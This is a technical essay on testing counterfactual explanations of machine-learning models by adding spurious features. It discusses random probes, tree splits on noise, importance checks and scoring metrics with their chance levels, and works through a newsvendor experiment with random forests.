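Feature selection is the task of deciding which columns a model needs. Researchers in this field have long added useless features, called random probes, on purpose. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* describes a competition in which Guyon, Gunn and colleagues hid probes in all five datasets. The probes had a similar distribution to the real features but carried no information about the labels, and they made up between 30% and 96% of each dataset's features. The score depended mainly on accuracy, and the share of probes among the selected features was a late tie-breaker.

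The winning entry had the lowest error rate, 6.8%, although on average 47.8% of the features it used were probes. Another entry by one of the winners had an error rate of 8.2% but used far fewer features, of which only 2.9% were probes. So high accuracy is poor evidence that a model ignores noise.

Kursa and Rudnicki's program Boruta (*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, 2010) makes its own probes. It adds a "shadow" copy of every feature, its values shuffled between observations, and trains a random forest on the result. A real feature counts as important only if it scores higher than the best shadow significantly more often than chance over many rounds. On one of the competition's datasets, with 20 informative features and 480 noise features, Boruta confirmed exactly the 20 informative ones. Kursa and Rudnicki credit the underlying idea to Stoppiglia, Dreyfus, Dubois and Oussar,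 whose paper appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research's *Special Issue on Variable and Feature Selection* (2003).

Boruta uses probes to find out which real features matter. In a test of explanations, the tester already knows which features matter and uses the probes to judge the explanation method.

### Four kinds of added feature

| Added feature | Carries information about the outcome? | What changes to it can reveal |
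|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | No | Explanations use chance patterns that the model learned |
| Shuffled copy of a real feature | No | The same, with realistic values |
| Feature correlated with a relevant one | Yes, but nothing beyond the relevant one | Explanations change a stand-in instead of the relevant feature |
| Feature the model is built to ignore | Makes no difference | The search or its code is faulty |

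Independent noise is the simplest kind of spurious feature, and Forel and colleagues used it. A shuffled copy of a real feature is better when the real features have unusual distributions, such as incomes with a few very large values. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) notes that shuffling removes the information but preserves the distribution. Trees can split a feature with many distinct values in more places than they can split a yes/no feature, so a fair comparison needs noise of the same type as the real features.

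Mentch and Zhou (2020) give a recipe for the third kind in *Getting Better from Worse*. If $X$ is a relevant feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Z$ is fresh standard normal noise, the new feature is

$$N = rX + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, Z,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $N$ and $X$. $N$ isn't spurious in the strict sense unless $r$ is 0, because it is informative by itself, but it adds nothing once $X$ is known. A tester can raise $r$ in steps and see when explanations start to change $N$ instead of $X$.

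Researchers can also tie the added feature directly to the label, which makes it a shortcut feature. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) does this with images. In one example, makeup was a confounder for hair colour, and the counterfactuals at first added or removed makeup. They changed the hair colour only after the researchers had corrected the classifier.

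Noise added as a spurious feature must not also affect the measurements of the real features. Otherwise it becomes a suppressor variable, which a good model should use to correct those measurements. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such variables in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

For the fourth kind, the tester withholds the new column from the model but lets the search change it, counting any change towards the distance as usual. The nearest explanation never changes this column, because undoing the change would bring the explanation closer to the original input without affecting the model's output. A heuristic search might still change it. The random version of DiCE, for example, optimises only weakly for sparsity, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).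 This check takes little effort and is worth running first, but it can't show what happens when a model has learned from noise.

### Why trees split on noise

An explanation may change a spurious feature because the model uses that feature, or because the explanation misrepresents a model that doesn't. The tester can't tell which without checking whether the model uses the feature.

*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) describes how a forest usually picks a split. It draws a random subset of the features and takes the split that most reduces the variation in outcomes within the two resulting groups. With two relevant features, two spurious ones and a subset of two, both features in the subset are spurious one time in six, and the tree must then split on a spurious feature or not split at all.

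A model can also choose a noise feature over a relevant one when few observations are left. Suppose three observations with high demand and three with low demand are left. Sorting them by a noise feature gives one of 20 equally likely orders of high and low, and two of these separate the high from the low perfectly. The chance of a perfect separation is therefore 10% with one noise feature, and 19% that at least one of two noise features achieves it. With ten high and ten low observations, the chance for one noise feature is about 1 in 92,000.

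The trees in Forel and colleagues' experiments had at most four rounds of splits. With 50 observations, the last round splits up to eight groups of about six observations each, compared with about 100 each when there are 800 observations. This fits with *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), which reports that splits on uninformative features are most frequent deep in the trees. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) found that irrelevant features had almost no importance in shallow trees but gained it as the trees grew deeper.

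This check is unnecessary for a nearest-neighbour predictor with an unweighted distance, because it always uses every feature. With two relevant and two spurious features on the same scale, the spurious ones account for about half of the distance between two contexts.

Checking whether a model relies on a cue before searching for explanations can also save work. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, takes the training texts that contain a suspicious cue but lack the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts that label significantly more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. *UNMASK* generates counterfactuals only for cues that pass this test.

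### Three checks of what the model uses

To measure **permutation importance**, the tester shuffles one feature's values between observations and records how much the model's error grows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result can be well above zero for a feature unrelated to the outcome. In its example, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, both are unrelated to the outcome, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$, which is always 0 on the original data. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 3. This result would mislead someone trying to learn which features are related to the outcome, but it is correct for testing explanations, because the model responds to $x_1$ and an explanation could change $x_1$ alone.

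A bigger problem is that a permutation importance near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. Permutation importance is an average over typical contexts, whereas a search for explanations looks for cases where a small change matters. In the earlier loan example, the last digit of the application number can affect only applicants who earn between £36,000 and £45,000. If few applicants are in that range, the digit's average importance is tiny.

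The usual error measures can also miss changes that matter for decisions. Suppose a shuffled feature moves all the weight from a past demand of 5 to demands of 2 and 8 in equal parts. The predicted average stays at 5. But if running out costs ten times as much per unit as overstocking, the best order rises from 5 to 8. It is therefore better to measure how often the recommended decision changes, or how much weight moves:

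$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| w_i(x) - w_i(\tilde{x}) \right|,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the context $x$ with the spurious feature's value replaced by a shuffled one. The result is 0 if no weight moves and 1 if all of it does.

Shuffling an added feature that is correlated with a relevant one also creates combinations that hardly occur in the data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that retraining the model without correlated features reduced their importance, but only shuffling them did not.

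For a forest, the tester can count how often the trees split on each feature. If the count is zero, changing that feature can't affect any weight, so the nearest explanation won't change it.

Positive counts are harder to interpret. In a forest of 100 trees, crossing one split in one tree moves at most 1% of the total weight, and often less. The count also doesn't show whether the weight moves towards outcomes that favour the alternative decision. Comparisons between features can be unfair too. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) found that split-based importance scores favour features with more possible split points, especially in deep trees.

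The tester can also retrain the model without the spurious feature and compare the two models' errors. This takes more computation, as *xplainfi* (2026) points out, because the other methods need only one trained model. It also measures something different. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the method compares two fitted models instead of holding one fixed.

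Equal errors don't prove that the first model didn't use the feature, since the second may use a substitute, and a larger error without the feature doesn't prove that it carries information. Mentch and Zhou simulated 100 observations with five weakly informative features and added up to 250 columns of pure noise to bagged trees, which are forests whose splits can use any feature. When the signal was weakest, predictions kept improving as noise columns were added, and with about 25 of them the trees already beat the best random forest trained without noise. They attribute this to the noise competing with the real features for splits, which limits overfitting. Pure noise can therefore be statistically significant in tests based on accuracy.

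For forests, it is probably best to count the splits on a spurious feature first and, if there are any, measure how often shuffling that feature changes the decision. Retraining without the spurious features is more useful for comparing explanations. If the nearest explanations are much closer for the model with spurious features than for the one without, the noise may be allowing smaller changes to flip the decision.

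### Defining the correct explanation by the model's behaviour

In their synthetic ground-truth framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the separate check by deriving the correct answer from the trained model. The true importance of a component $j$ of the input is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus j),$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x \setminus j$ is the input with that component removed or changed. This works even if the model is inaccurate. Their time-series classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only 0.63.

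The inputs have to be synthetic so that removing a component doesn't produce something the model has never seen. For the image test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of artificial birds. The images come from an existing framework whose training data includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings isn't unusual. For the time series, they traced each bird's outline and recorded the outline's distance from a central point.

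The tabular test had three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was 1 if a sum of sines of the features, weighted by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exceeded 0.6. A small neural network learned this rule almost perfectly. The intervention lowered one feature by one step.

They then compared nine methods that give each feature an importance score. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the best method scored 0.38 for the images and 0.52 for the time series. On the tabular data, the model's plain gradient scored 0.98, the next best method 0.78 and the popular method LIME 0.56. But the gradient had an advantage, because it measures almost exactly the effect of a tiny step.

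The framework isn't a substitute for testing with spurious features, because none of the nine results is about counterfactual search and all three tabular features were relevant. Its definition of true importance would also need larger steps for forests, about as large as the changes that explanations make. A step of 0.01 may cross no split, and then even a relevant feature would get a true importance of zero.

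### Where the alternative decision comes from

Forel and colleagues compute each alternative decision from a second, randomly drawn context. Any spurious features they add take random values in both contexts.

Let the original context be $(r_0, s_0)$ and the alternative context $(r_1, s_1)$, where $r$ stands for the relevant features and $s$ for the spurious ones. The alternative decision is optimal in $(r_1, s_1)$. If the model ignores the spurious features, that decision is also optimal in $(r_1, s_0)$, so there is an absolute explanation that changes only relevant features. If the model uses the spurious features, its best decision in $(r_1, s_0)$ may be different. Making the alternative decision optimal may then require changing the spurious features, which is not a fault of the explanation method.

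Computing the alternative decision from $(r_1, s_0)$ solves this problem because it guarantees that an absolute explanation without spurious changes exists, though it may not be the nearest one. Comparing the results with those for $(r_1, s_1)$ shows how much the random spurious values contributed.

A third version, $(r_0, s_1)$, changes only the spurious features. The share of these tasks in which the system recommends a different decision is another direct measure of how much the model relies on those features.

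Random spurious values also affect the direction from the original context to the alternative one. With two relevant and two spurious features on the same scale, the spurious features account for half of the squared distance between the contexts on average. An explanation that moves straight toward the alternative context will therefore change the spurious features substantially.

### Controls

- **Several sample sizes.** Forel and colleagues used between 50 and 800 past observations. If explanations change spurious features less as the data grows, chance splits are the likely cause. If the share stays the same, the cause probably lies in the criterion, the distance or the way the tester generated the tasks.
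- **Repeated draws.** A single noise column can match the outcomes by luck. Kursa and Rudnicki saw unimportant features occasionally beat the best shadow, which is why Boruta reshuffles the shadows in every round. Forel and colleagues ran 100 repetitions of their main experiments and resampled the training data each time. When the search is random too, it needs its own repetitions. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* used 50 different random seeds for both the model and the search.
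- **Equal feature scales.** Because the distance depends on the units, the search will otherwise favour whichever feature happens to be cheaper to change. Drawing all features from the same distribution, as Forel and colleagues did, avoids this.
- **Removing trivial tasks.** When the two decisions tie in the original context, the nearest explanation changes nothing, so the share of the change that falls on relevant features is zero divided by zero.

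Across all of Forel and colleagues' sample sizes and forest sizes, trivial tasks made up 0 to 2% of newsvendor tasks, 42 to 53% of ordinary shortest-path tasks, and 61 to 74% of shortest-path tasks that used the conditional value-at-risk. With nearest neighbours and 200 observations, the share of trivial tasks in the ordinary shortest-path problem rose from 11% to 35% when $k$ increased from 10 to 30. If $k$ equalled the number of observations, every context would get the same weights, so every task would be trivial.

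Removing these trivial tasks changes the sample, because only tasks in which the context affects the decision remain. A tester should therefore report how many tasks were trivial and prefer a problem with few of them. Forel and colleagues chose the newsvendor problem for their study of feature changes partly for this reason.

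## Scoring an explanation: where the changes fall

Once the search has returned an explanation, the tester needs to turn the change in each feature into a score. Forel and colleagues used two scores. One measures how much of the change falls on relevant features, though a change in a random direction does surprisingly well on it. The other measures whether the change points towards the alternative context, but a good explanation can score badly on this measure.

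### Relevant share and alignment

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change that the explanation makes, and let $a = x^{\text{alt}} - x$ be the change that leads to the alternative context. The subscripts $R$ and $S$ stand for the relevant and the spurious features. The relevant share $p$ and the alignment $c$ are

$$p = \frac{\lVert \delta_R \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}, \qquad c = \frac{\delta \cdot a}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \, \lVert a \rVert_2}.$$

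The relevant share is 1 if the explanation changes no spurious features and 0 if it changes only spurious features. The share ignores direction, so raising a relevant feature gives the same score as lowering it by the same amount.

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Forel and colleagues call it a correlation. Alignment doesn't depend on the length of either change, so even a tiny step straight towards the alternative context has an alignment of 1.

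The formula that Forel and colleagues print for the relevant share is different. In the symbols above, it is

$$\frac{\lVert x^{\text{alt}}_R - x_R \rVert_2}{\lVert x^{\text{alt}} - x \rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert a_R \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_2}.$$

The explanation $x'$ doesn't appear in the formula, so read literally, the formula would give a relative and an absolute explanation the same score whenever they belong to the same task. But the paper reports clearly different scores for the two types, so $x^{\text{alt}}$ is almost certainly a mistake for $x'$. The definition of $p$ above assumes this, though the paper doesn't confirm it.

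Suppose there are four features on the same scale, the first two relevant and the last two spurious, and the alternative change is (1, 1, 1, 1). The table shows scores for six possible explanations, along with two further measures, the relevant share in L1 and the number of spurious features changed.

| Change | Relevant share | Relevant share in L1 | Spurious features changed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
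| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.59 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The changes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same alignment, although one changes only a relevant feature and the other only a spurious one. Alignment alone therefore can't show whether explanations avoid changing spurious features.

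The squares of the relevant and spurious shares add up to 1. So although Forel and colleagues describe the relevant share as a percentage of the changes, a relevant share of 71% doesn't leave 29% for the spurious features. In (1, 1, 1, 1), the relevant and spurious parts each have a length of √2 and the whole change has a length of 2, so each part has a share of about 0.71. Even with a relevant share of 0.9, the spurious part is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, of the total length, which makes it almost half as long as the relevant part.

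### The share in L1, and counts

Replacing the L2 lengths with sums of absolute changes gives the relevant share in L1:

$$p_1 = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} |\delta_j|}{\sum_{j} |\delta_j|}.$$

The relevant and spurious shares now add up to 1, so $p_1$ is a percentage. It also fits a search that minimises the L1 distance, such as Forel and colleagues', because it is the fraction of that distance that comes from relevant features. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a similar score for image explanations, dividing the importance that a method assigns to the pixels of the relevant objects by the importance it assigns to the whole image.

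Neither share shows how many spurious features changed. The change (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1) has a relevant share of 0.99, but a user who reads the explanation sees a list of three changes, two of them to pure noise. The tester should therefore also report the count

$$m = \sum_{j \in S} \mathbf{1}(\delta_j \neq 0),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the L0 distance restricted to the spurious features. In practice the count needs a small tolerance, since a solver may return 0.3000001 for a feature that was 0.3. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, list similar counts for methods that score each feature's importance, where only features above some threshold count.

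The same review lists the fraction of features changed as an alternative to the count, but that fraction is hard to compare between problems with different numbers of features. In Forel and colleagues' shortest-path tests, relative explanations changed an average of 2.8 features when there were 5 and 3.6 when there were 500. The fraction fell from more than half to under 1%, even though a user would have had slightly more changes to read.

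The German research centre DFKI, which hosts an online version of the review, also mentions precision and recall over the truly important features. For a counterfactual explanation, precision would be the fraction of changed features that are relevant, which is 1/3 for (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1). Recall would be the fraction of relevant features that changed. Recall is a poor fit because a loan applicant who needs only a higher income gains nothing from an explanation that also changes a second relevant feature.

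*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called "completeness", which has the same problem and another one. It takes the five features that most influence the model's prediction, as estimated by the attribution method SHAP, and measures what share of their combined influence comes from features the counterfactual changed. If the model relies on a spurious feature, changing that feature raises completeness.

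### What a random change would score

Forel and colleagues don't say what relevant share to expect by chance. It is not 1/2 for a share measured in L2, even with two relevant and two spurious features.

The following derivation is not in their paper. To get a random direction in four equally scaled dimensions, draw four independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_4$ as the changes. The squared relevant share is

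$$p^2 = \frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2}{(g_1^2 + g_2^2) + (g_3^2 + g_4^2)}.$$

The sum of two squared standard normals has an exponential distribution. If two independent quantities have the same exponential distribution, the first divided by their sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So $p^2$ is uniform on that interval, and the mean relevant share is

$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{u}\, du = \frac{2}{3}.$$

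About 19% of random directions have a relevant share above 0.9, so a single explanation with a share of 0.9 is weak evidence that a method avoids noise.

The chance level also depends on the number of features. With two spurious features and $r$ relevant ones, the same kind of calculation gives a mean of $r/(r+1)$, or 0.91 for ten relevant features and 0.99 for a hundred. With two relevant and ten spurious features, the mean is 0.37. Relevant shares from experiments with different numbers of features are comparable only if the tester reports the chance level next to them.

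A random direction changes every feature, though, and many explanations change only one or two. If a search changed only one of the four features, chosen at random, the relevant share would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean would be 1/2. If it changed two randomly chosen features by equal amounts, the mean would be 0.64. A fairer baseline keeps the sizes of an explanation's changes and shuffles them among the features. For (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1), this gives an average relevant share of 0.55, compared with 0.99 for the explanation itself.

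The L1 share avoids this complication. When the changes are shuffled, each feature has the same expected fraction of the total, and these fractions add up to 1. The expected L1 share is therefore the fraction of features that are relevant, here 1/2, however sparse the explanation is. The squared relevant share $p^2$ has the same property for the same reason. Either seems a better main score than $p$.

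The chance level for alignment is zero, because a random direction is as likely to point away from the alternative context as towards it. An alignment of 0.7 is far above chance in four dimensions, where only about 9% of random directions score higher, while a relevant share of 0.7 is close to average.

Scoring against a chance level has a precedent in work on image classifiers. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) added watermarks to pictures of cats and dogs and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image, so a score of 1 means that the two were equal. The watermarks scored well above 1 whether or not they had carried information about the animal during training, and even when the model had been trained on images without watermarks. The explanation methods behaved much like an edge-detection filter that doesn't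 use the model.

A score far from chance can therefore have a cause unrelated to what the model learned. Unequal feature scales could have a similar effect in a test of counterfactual explanations. A simple baseline, comparable to the edge filter, is to step straight from the original context to the alternative one without a search.

### Why avoiding noise lowers alignment

If the alternative change includes spurious features, an explanation can't both leave those features alone and point exactly at the alternative context. This conflict has a precise limit, which again doesn't appear in Forel and colleagues' paper. If $\delta_S = 0$, only the relevant features contribute to the dot product, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

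$$c = \frac{\delta_R \cdot a_R}{\lVert \delta_R \rVert_2 \, \lVert a \rVert_2} \le \frac{\lVert a_R \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the relevant share of the *alternative* change. For (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 0.71, which the explanation (1, 1, 0, 0) reaches. Taken literally, Forel and colleagues' printed formula computes this same share, which is the highest alignment an explanation can reach without changing a spurious feature.

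In their experiment, both contexts come from independent standard normal distributions, so the difference between them has a random direction and the ceiling also averages 2/3. Sparse explanations have an even lower ceiling. Changing only one relevant feature, in the right direction, gives an average alignment of 0.60 if it is the one in which the two contexts differ more, and 0.42 if it is one of the two chosen at random.

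The two criteria also conflict when alignment is perfect. An explanation with an alignment of 1 makes a scaled copy of the alternative change, so it has the same relevant share. The average relevant share is then 2/3, which is the chance level.

Between these extremes, the conflict is milder than it may seem. If the relevant share of the alternative change is $q$, the highest alignment an explanation with relevant share $p$ can have is

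$$c_{\max} = pq + \sqrt{1 - p^2}\,\sqrt{1 - q^2}.$$

With $q$ = 0.71, this is 0.71 when the relevant share is 1, but it rises to 0.80 at a share of 0.99 and 0.94 at 0.9. The change (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) does well on both scores, even though it moves each spurious feature half as far as each relevant one.

An explanation can therefore have low alignment without being faulty, because the alternative context is only one of the contexts in which the alternative decision does well, and its spurious values are random. The cosine between $\delta_R$ and $a_R$ alone is a better test of whether an explanation changes the relevant features in the right direction. It is 1 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0.71 for (1, 0, 0, 0), and it has no ceiling below 1. Computing the alternative decision from a context with the original spurious values also removes the ceiling, because $a_S$ is then zero.

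### When does an explanation "avoid" spurious features?

Saying that an explanation avoids spurious features could mean that it doesn't change them at all, that it changes them only a little, or that it changes them less than chance would. A tester should pick one of these meanings before looking at the results.

The strictest condition is **no change at all** to the spurious features. It doesn't require choosing between L1 and L2, and it is probably what a user would understand by "avoid". A similar rule exists for features that a person can't change, such as their age. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) counts a counterfactual as actionable only if every feature it changes is in an allowed set. If a model ignores the spurious features, the nearest explanation never changes them, so a weaker condition makes no sense for that model.

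For a forest with a few splits on noise, the condition may be too strict, because an explanation can fail it just because the model itself uses noise. Sparse explanations can also pass by chance. An explanation that changes one of our four features at random leaves the spurious ones unchanged half the time, and one that changes two does so one time in six. The fraction of explanations that pass is therefore more informative than any single pass, but it also needs to be compared with the fraction expected by chance.

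A tester could instead allow a small share of the L1 change, say up to 10%, to fall on spurious features. An explanation with an occasional split on a noise feature could then pass, while one that consists largely of noise would still fail. But the limit is arbitrary, and the measured share depends on the units of the features. Averages can also hide very different results. A method that puts an average of 90% of the change on relevant features might put 10% on noise every time, or it might change only relevant features in nine explanations out of ten and only noise in the tenth.

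The limit is also hard to justify by what users would tolerate. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including the number of changed features, the L1 distance and completeness. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining metrics didn't reliably predict the ratings any better. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed weaker ones. None of the metrics measured changes to features known to be noise, so how much users mind such changes is still unknown.

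The **chance criterion** requires only that the relevant share be higher than it is for random or shuffled changes. It needs no arbitrary limit and adjusts for the number of features, so it is the best of the three for testing whether a method distinguishes relevant from spurious features at all. Dembinsky and colleagues list random feature selection among the baselines researchers use for other kinds of explanation.

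It is also the easiest condition to pass. The relevant share of a random direction has a standard deviation of 0.24, so over 100 independent tasks its mean has a standard error of about 0.024. An average share of 0.75 would be significantly above the chance level of 2/3. But a change with a share of 0.75 has a spurious part almost nine tenths as long as its relevant part, so few people would say it avoids noise.

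The right condition depends on the claim. "The method favours relevant features" requires only a score better than chance, while "the explanations don't involve noise" requires a spurious count of zero in nearly every task. For an intermediate claim such as "the explanations mostly change relevant features", the L1 share is the natural measure, and the tester should report both its mean and its spread. It seems best to publish the count, the L1 share and the alignment separately, each with its chance level.

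## The newsvendor experiment and why the two criteria differ

Forel and colleagues tested whether explanations change spurious features in a newsvendor problem, where a shop decides how much of each product to order before it knows the demand. They added two noise features to the two that affect demand, then searched for the nearest relative and absolute explanations. The relative explanations mostly changed the relevant features, while the absolute ones changed all four about equally.

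### The decision problem

The shop sells 20 products. Feature $x_1$ affects demand for products 1 to 10, and $x_2$ affects demand for products 11 to 20. Both features are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The demand for each product follows a truncated normal distribution centred on 3, with a spread of $\exp(x_1)$ or $\exp(x_2)$. A leftover unit of product $j$ costs $j$, and a unit of unmet demand costs $10j$. Because running out is ten times as expensive as overstocking, the best order without a budget covers demand with probability 10/11, or about 91%. The table shows this order for different values of a feature, assuming that $\exp(x)$ is the standard deviation and that the truncation is at zero.

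| Value of the feature | Average demand | Best order without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.34 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 6.84 |
| 2 | 7.13 | 14.50 |

Between −1 and 0, the feature has almost no effect on average demand, but it raises the best order by about a quarter because demand becomes more variable.

The shop can order at most 100 units in total, or 5 per product on average. Under the same assumptions, the best orders would exceed this limit in roughly 40% of contexts. The shop then has to cut some orders to make room for others, so the order for any product can depend on both features.

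Unit costs also differ a lot between products. Products 11 to 20 account for 155 of the 210 cost units, or 74%, so $x_2$ will usually affect the total cost more than $x_1$ does.

The two spurious features are also standard normal and independent of demand. Forel and colleagues used forests of 100 trees with at most four rounds of splits, measured distance in L1, and varied the number of past observations from 50 to 800. As in their other tests, each alternative decision came from a second random context, which here had its own random spurious values.

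### What the explanations changed

Forel and colleagues first measured alignment without any spurious features. The absolute explanations pointed almost exactly at the alternative context, while the relative ones mostly pointed towards it, but less closely. Forel and colleagues suggest that the relative criterion allows sparser explanations, which the L1 distance favours. This is plausible, because an explanation that changes only one of two features, in the right direction, has an average alignment of 0.90 if that feature is the one in which the contexts differ more, and 0.64 if it is chosen at random.

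With the two spurious features added, the relative explanations tended to change only relevant features but didn't always move towards the alternative context. The absolute explanations tended to change all features equally and stayed almost completely aligned with the alternative context. The pattern was the same at all six sample sizes. The paper shows these scores in charts but doesn't list the values.

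For each type of explanation, one of these results largely follows from the other. Because the absolute explanations pointed almost exactly at the alternative context, their average relevant share was probably close to 2/3, the level expected from changes in random directions. The lower alignment of the relative explanations results partly from avoiding noise and is not a separate weakness.

### An exact search leaves unused features alone

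The absolute explanations changed features that carry no information about demand. A short proof shows that an exact search would not change these features needlessly, so with such a search there must be another reason for the changes.

Suppose that the model ignores feature $s$, so that the weights $w_i(x)$ never depend on it. Let $x'$ be an explanation that changes $s$, and let $x''$ be the same context with $s$ set back to its original value. All weights are the same in $x'$ and $x''$, so every decision $z$ has the same cost in both:

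$$C(z, x'') = C(z, x').$$

If $x'$ meets the relative criterion, then so does $x''$, and the same is true of the absolute criterion. But $x''$ is closer to the original context $x$:

$$\sum_j |x''_j - x_j| = \sum_j |x'_j - x_j| - |x'_s - x_s| < \sum_j |x'_j - x_j|.$$

So $x'$ was not the nearest explanation.

The proof works for any distance that always shrinks when one feature returns to its original value, such as L0 or L2. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that optimising for sparsity makes explanations ignore features that the model doesn't use. The plain L2 distance has the same effect, even though it does little to favour sparse explanations.

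The proof can fail in three situations:

- The distance counts only the largest change. Smaller changes to other features are then free, so the search has no reason to undo them.
- The search accepts only realistic contexts, and $x''$ is not realistic enough.
- The search stops before it has found the nearest explanation.

The result for forests also has a geometric explanation. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) uses the fact that any tree ensemble is equivalent to a single tree that divides the feature space into boxes. The nearest counterfactual is the point closest to the original input in the nearest box with the desired outcome. If no tree splits on a feature, every box covers that feature's whole range, so the nearest counterfactual keeps the original value.

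Forel and colleagues' search is exact and none of the three exceptions seems to apply, so their forests must have used the spurious features. They don't report a direct check, such as a count of the splits on each feature. But both types of explanation came from the same kind of forest, so the forests' use of spurious features can't by itself explain why only the absolute explanations changed those features so much.

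### Why the forest used the noise

Chance splits in small groups of observations partly explain this, particularly with 50 observations. Continuous noise variables are especially prone to such splits. *Consistency of Random Survival Forests* (2008) added 25 continuous and 25 binary noise variables to a medical dataset and found that the importance scores of the continuous ones varied more widely.

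Trees can avoid some of these splits by comparing several features each time. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) mentions this as an advantage over choosing the feature completely at random. In the version of scikit-learn that Forel and colleagues used, regression forests compare all features at every split by default. A tree then splits on a spurious feature only if that feature scores better than both relevant ones.

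In this problem, that may happen often even with a lot of data. The standard training procedure minimises the squared error in predicted demand, so it chooses splits that separate high from low average demand. But the table above shows that average demand barely changes while a feature is below zero. Both relevant features are below zero in a quarter of all contexts. In that region, a split on a relevant feature has almost no real advantage over a split on noise, yet each tree still makes its remaining rounds of splits.

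This would help explain why the results looked the same with 800 observations as with 50, although Forel and colleagues don't test it. They mention another kind of forest that chooses its splits by the cost of the resulting decisions. Such a forest could detect that more variable demand calls for larger orders, so it might rely less on noise.

### One condition against forty

The relative criterion compares only the total costs of two decisions. If the alternative orders are too large for products 1 to 10 in some context, savings on products 11 to 20 can offset the extra cost. Changing one feature may therefore be enough to satisfy the criterion, and $x_2$ is often a good candidate because it affects the more expensive products.

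Under the absolute criterion, every order has to be right. There are infinitely many other decisions to compare with, but the cost of each product is convex, so it is enough to check whether a slightly smaller or slightly larger order would be cheaper. For product $j$, let $W_j^{<}$ be the total weight of the past observations in which demand was below the alternative order, and let $W_j^{\le}$ be the weight of those in which it was no higher than the order. If the budget doesn't matter, the order is optimal exactly when

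$$W_j^{<} \le \tfrac{10}{11} \le W_j^{\le}.$$

If the left inequality fails, a smaller order would be cheaper. If the right one fails, a larger order would be cheaper. With 20 products, this makes 40 inequalities. (When the shop uses its whole budget, the threshold of 10/11 becomes $(10 - \lambda/j)/11$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the same for all products. The number of inequalities doesn't change.)

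Each pair of inequalities can hold for a range of weights, because the two sums differ by the weight of the observations whose demand exactly equals the order. A small shift in weight may therefore leave a given order optimal, but the same shift has to keep the orders for all 20 products optimal. If each order had a 90% chance of staying optimal, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would stay optimal would be only 12%.

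The alternative context meets all 40 conditions because the alternative orders came from it. If the forest uses the spurious features, its weights in that context depend partly on their values. Changing only the relevant features then reproduces some of the weights but not all, and may leave a few of the 20 orders slightly wrong. The absolute criterion doesn't allow these errors, even if their effect on total cost is tiny.

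The number of conditions also affects sparsity. If the conditions were linear in the features, there would always be a nearest explanation under L1 that changes no more features than there are conditions, a standard result of linear programming. With a single condition, changing the feature with the largest effect per unit of distance is enough. With 40 conditions and only four features, the result doesn't limit the number of changes. A forest's weights change in jumps, so this is only a rough guide to the experiment.

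Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, note that in linear decision problems each decision is optimal only for predictions inside its own region, so a feature can change the prediction a lot without moving it into another region. An absolute explanation has to move the prediction into the region of the alternative decision. A relative explanation only has to move it across one straight boundary, beyond which the alternative is at least as good as the original decision. For example, if the feasible decisions form a regular polygon with 20 corners, each corner is optimal for 5% of the directions in which the vector of predicted costs can point, but at least as good as any given other corner for half of them.

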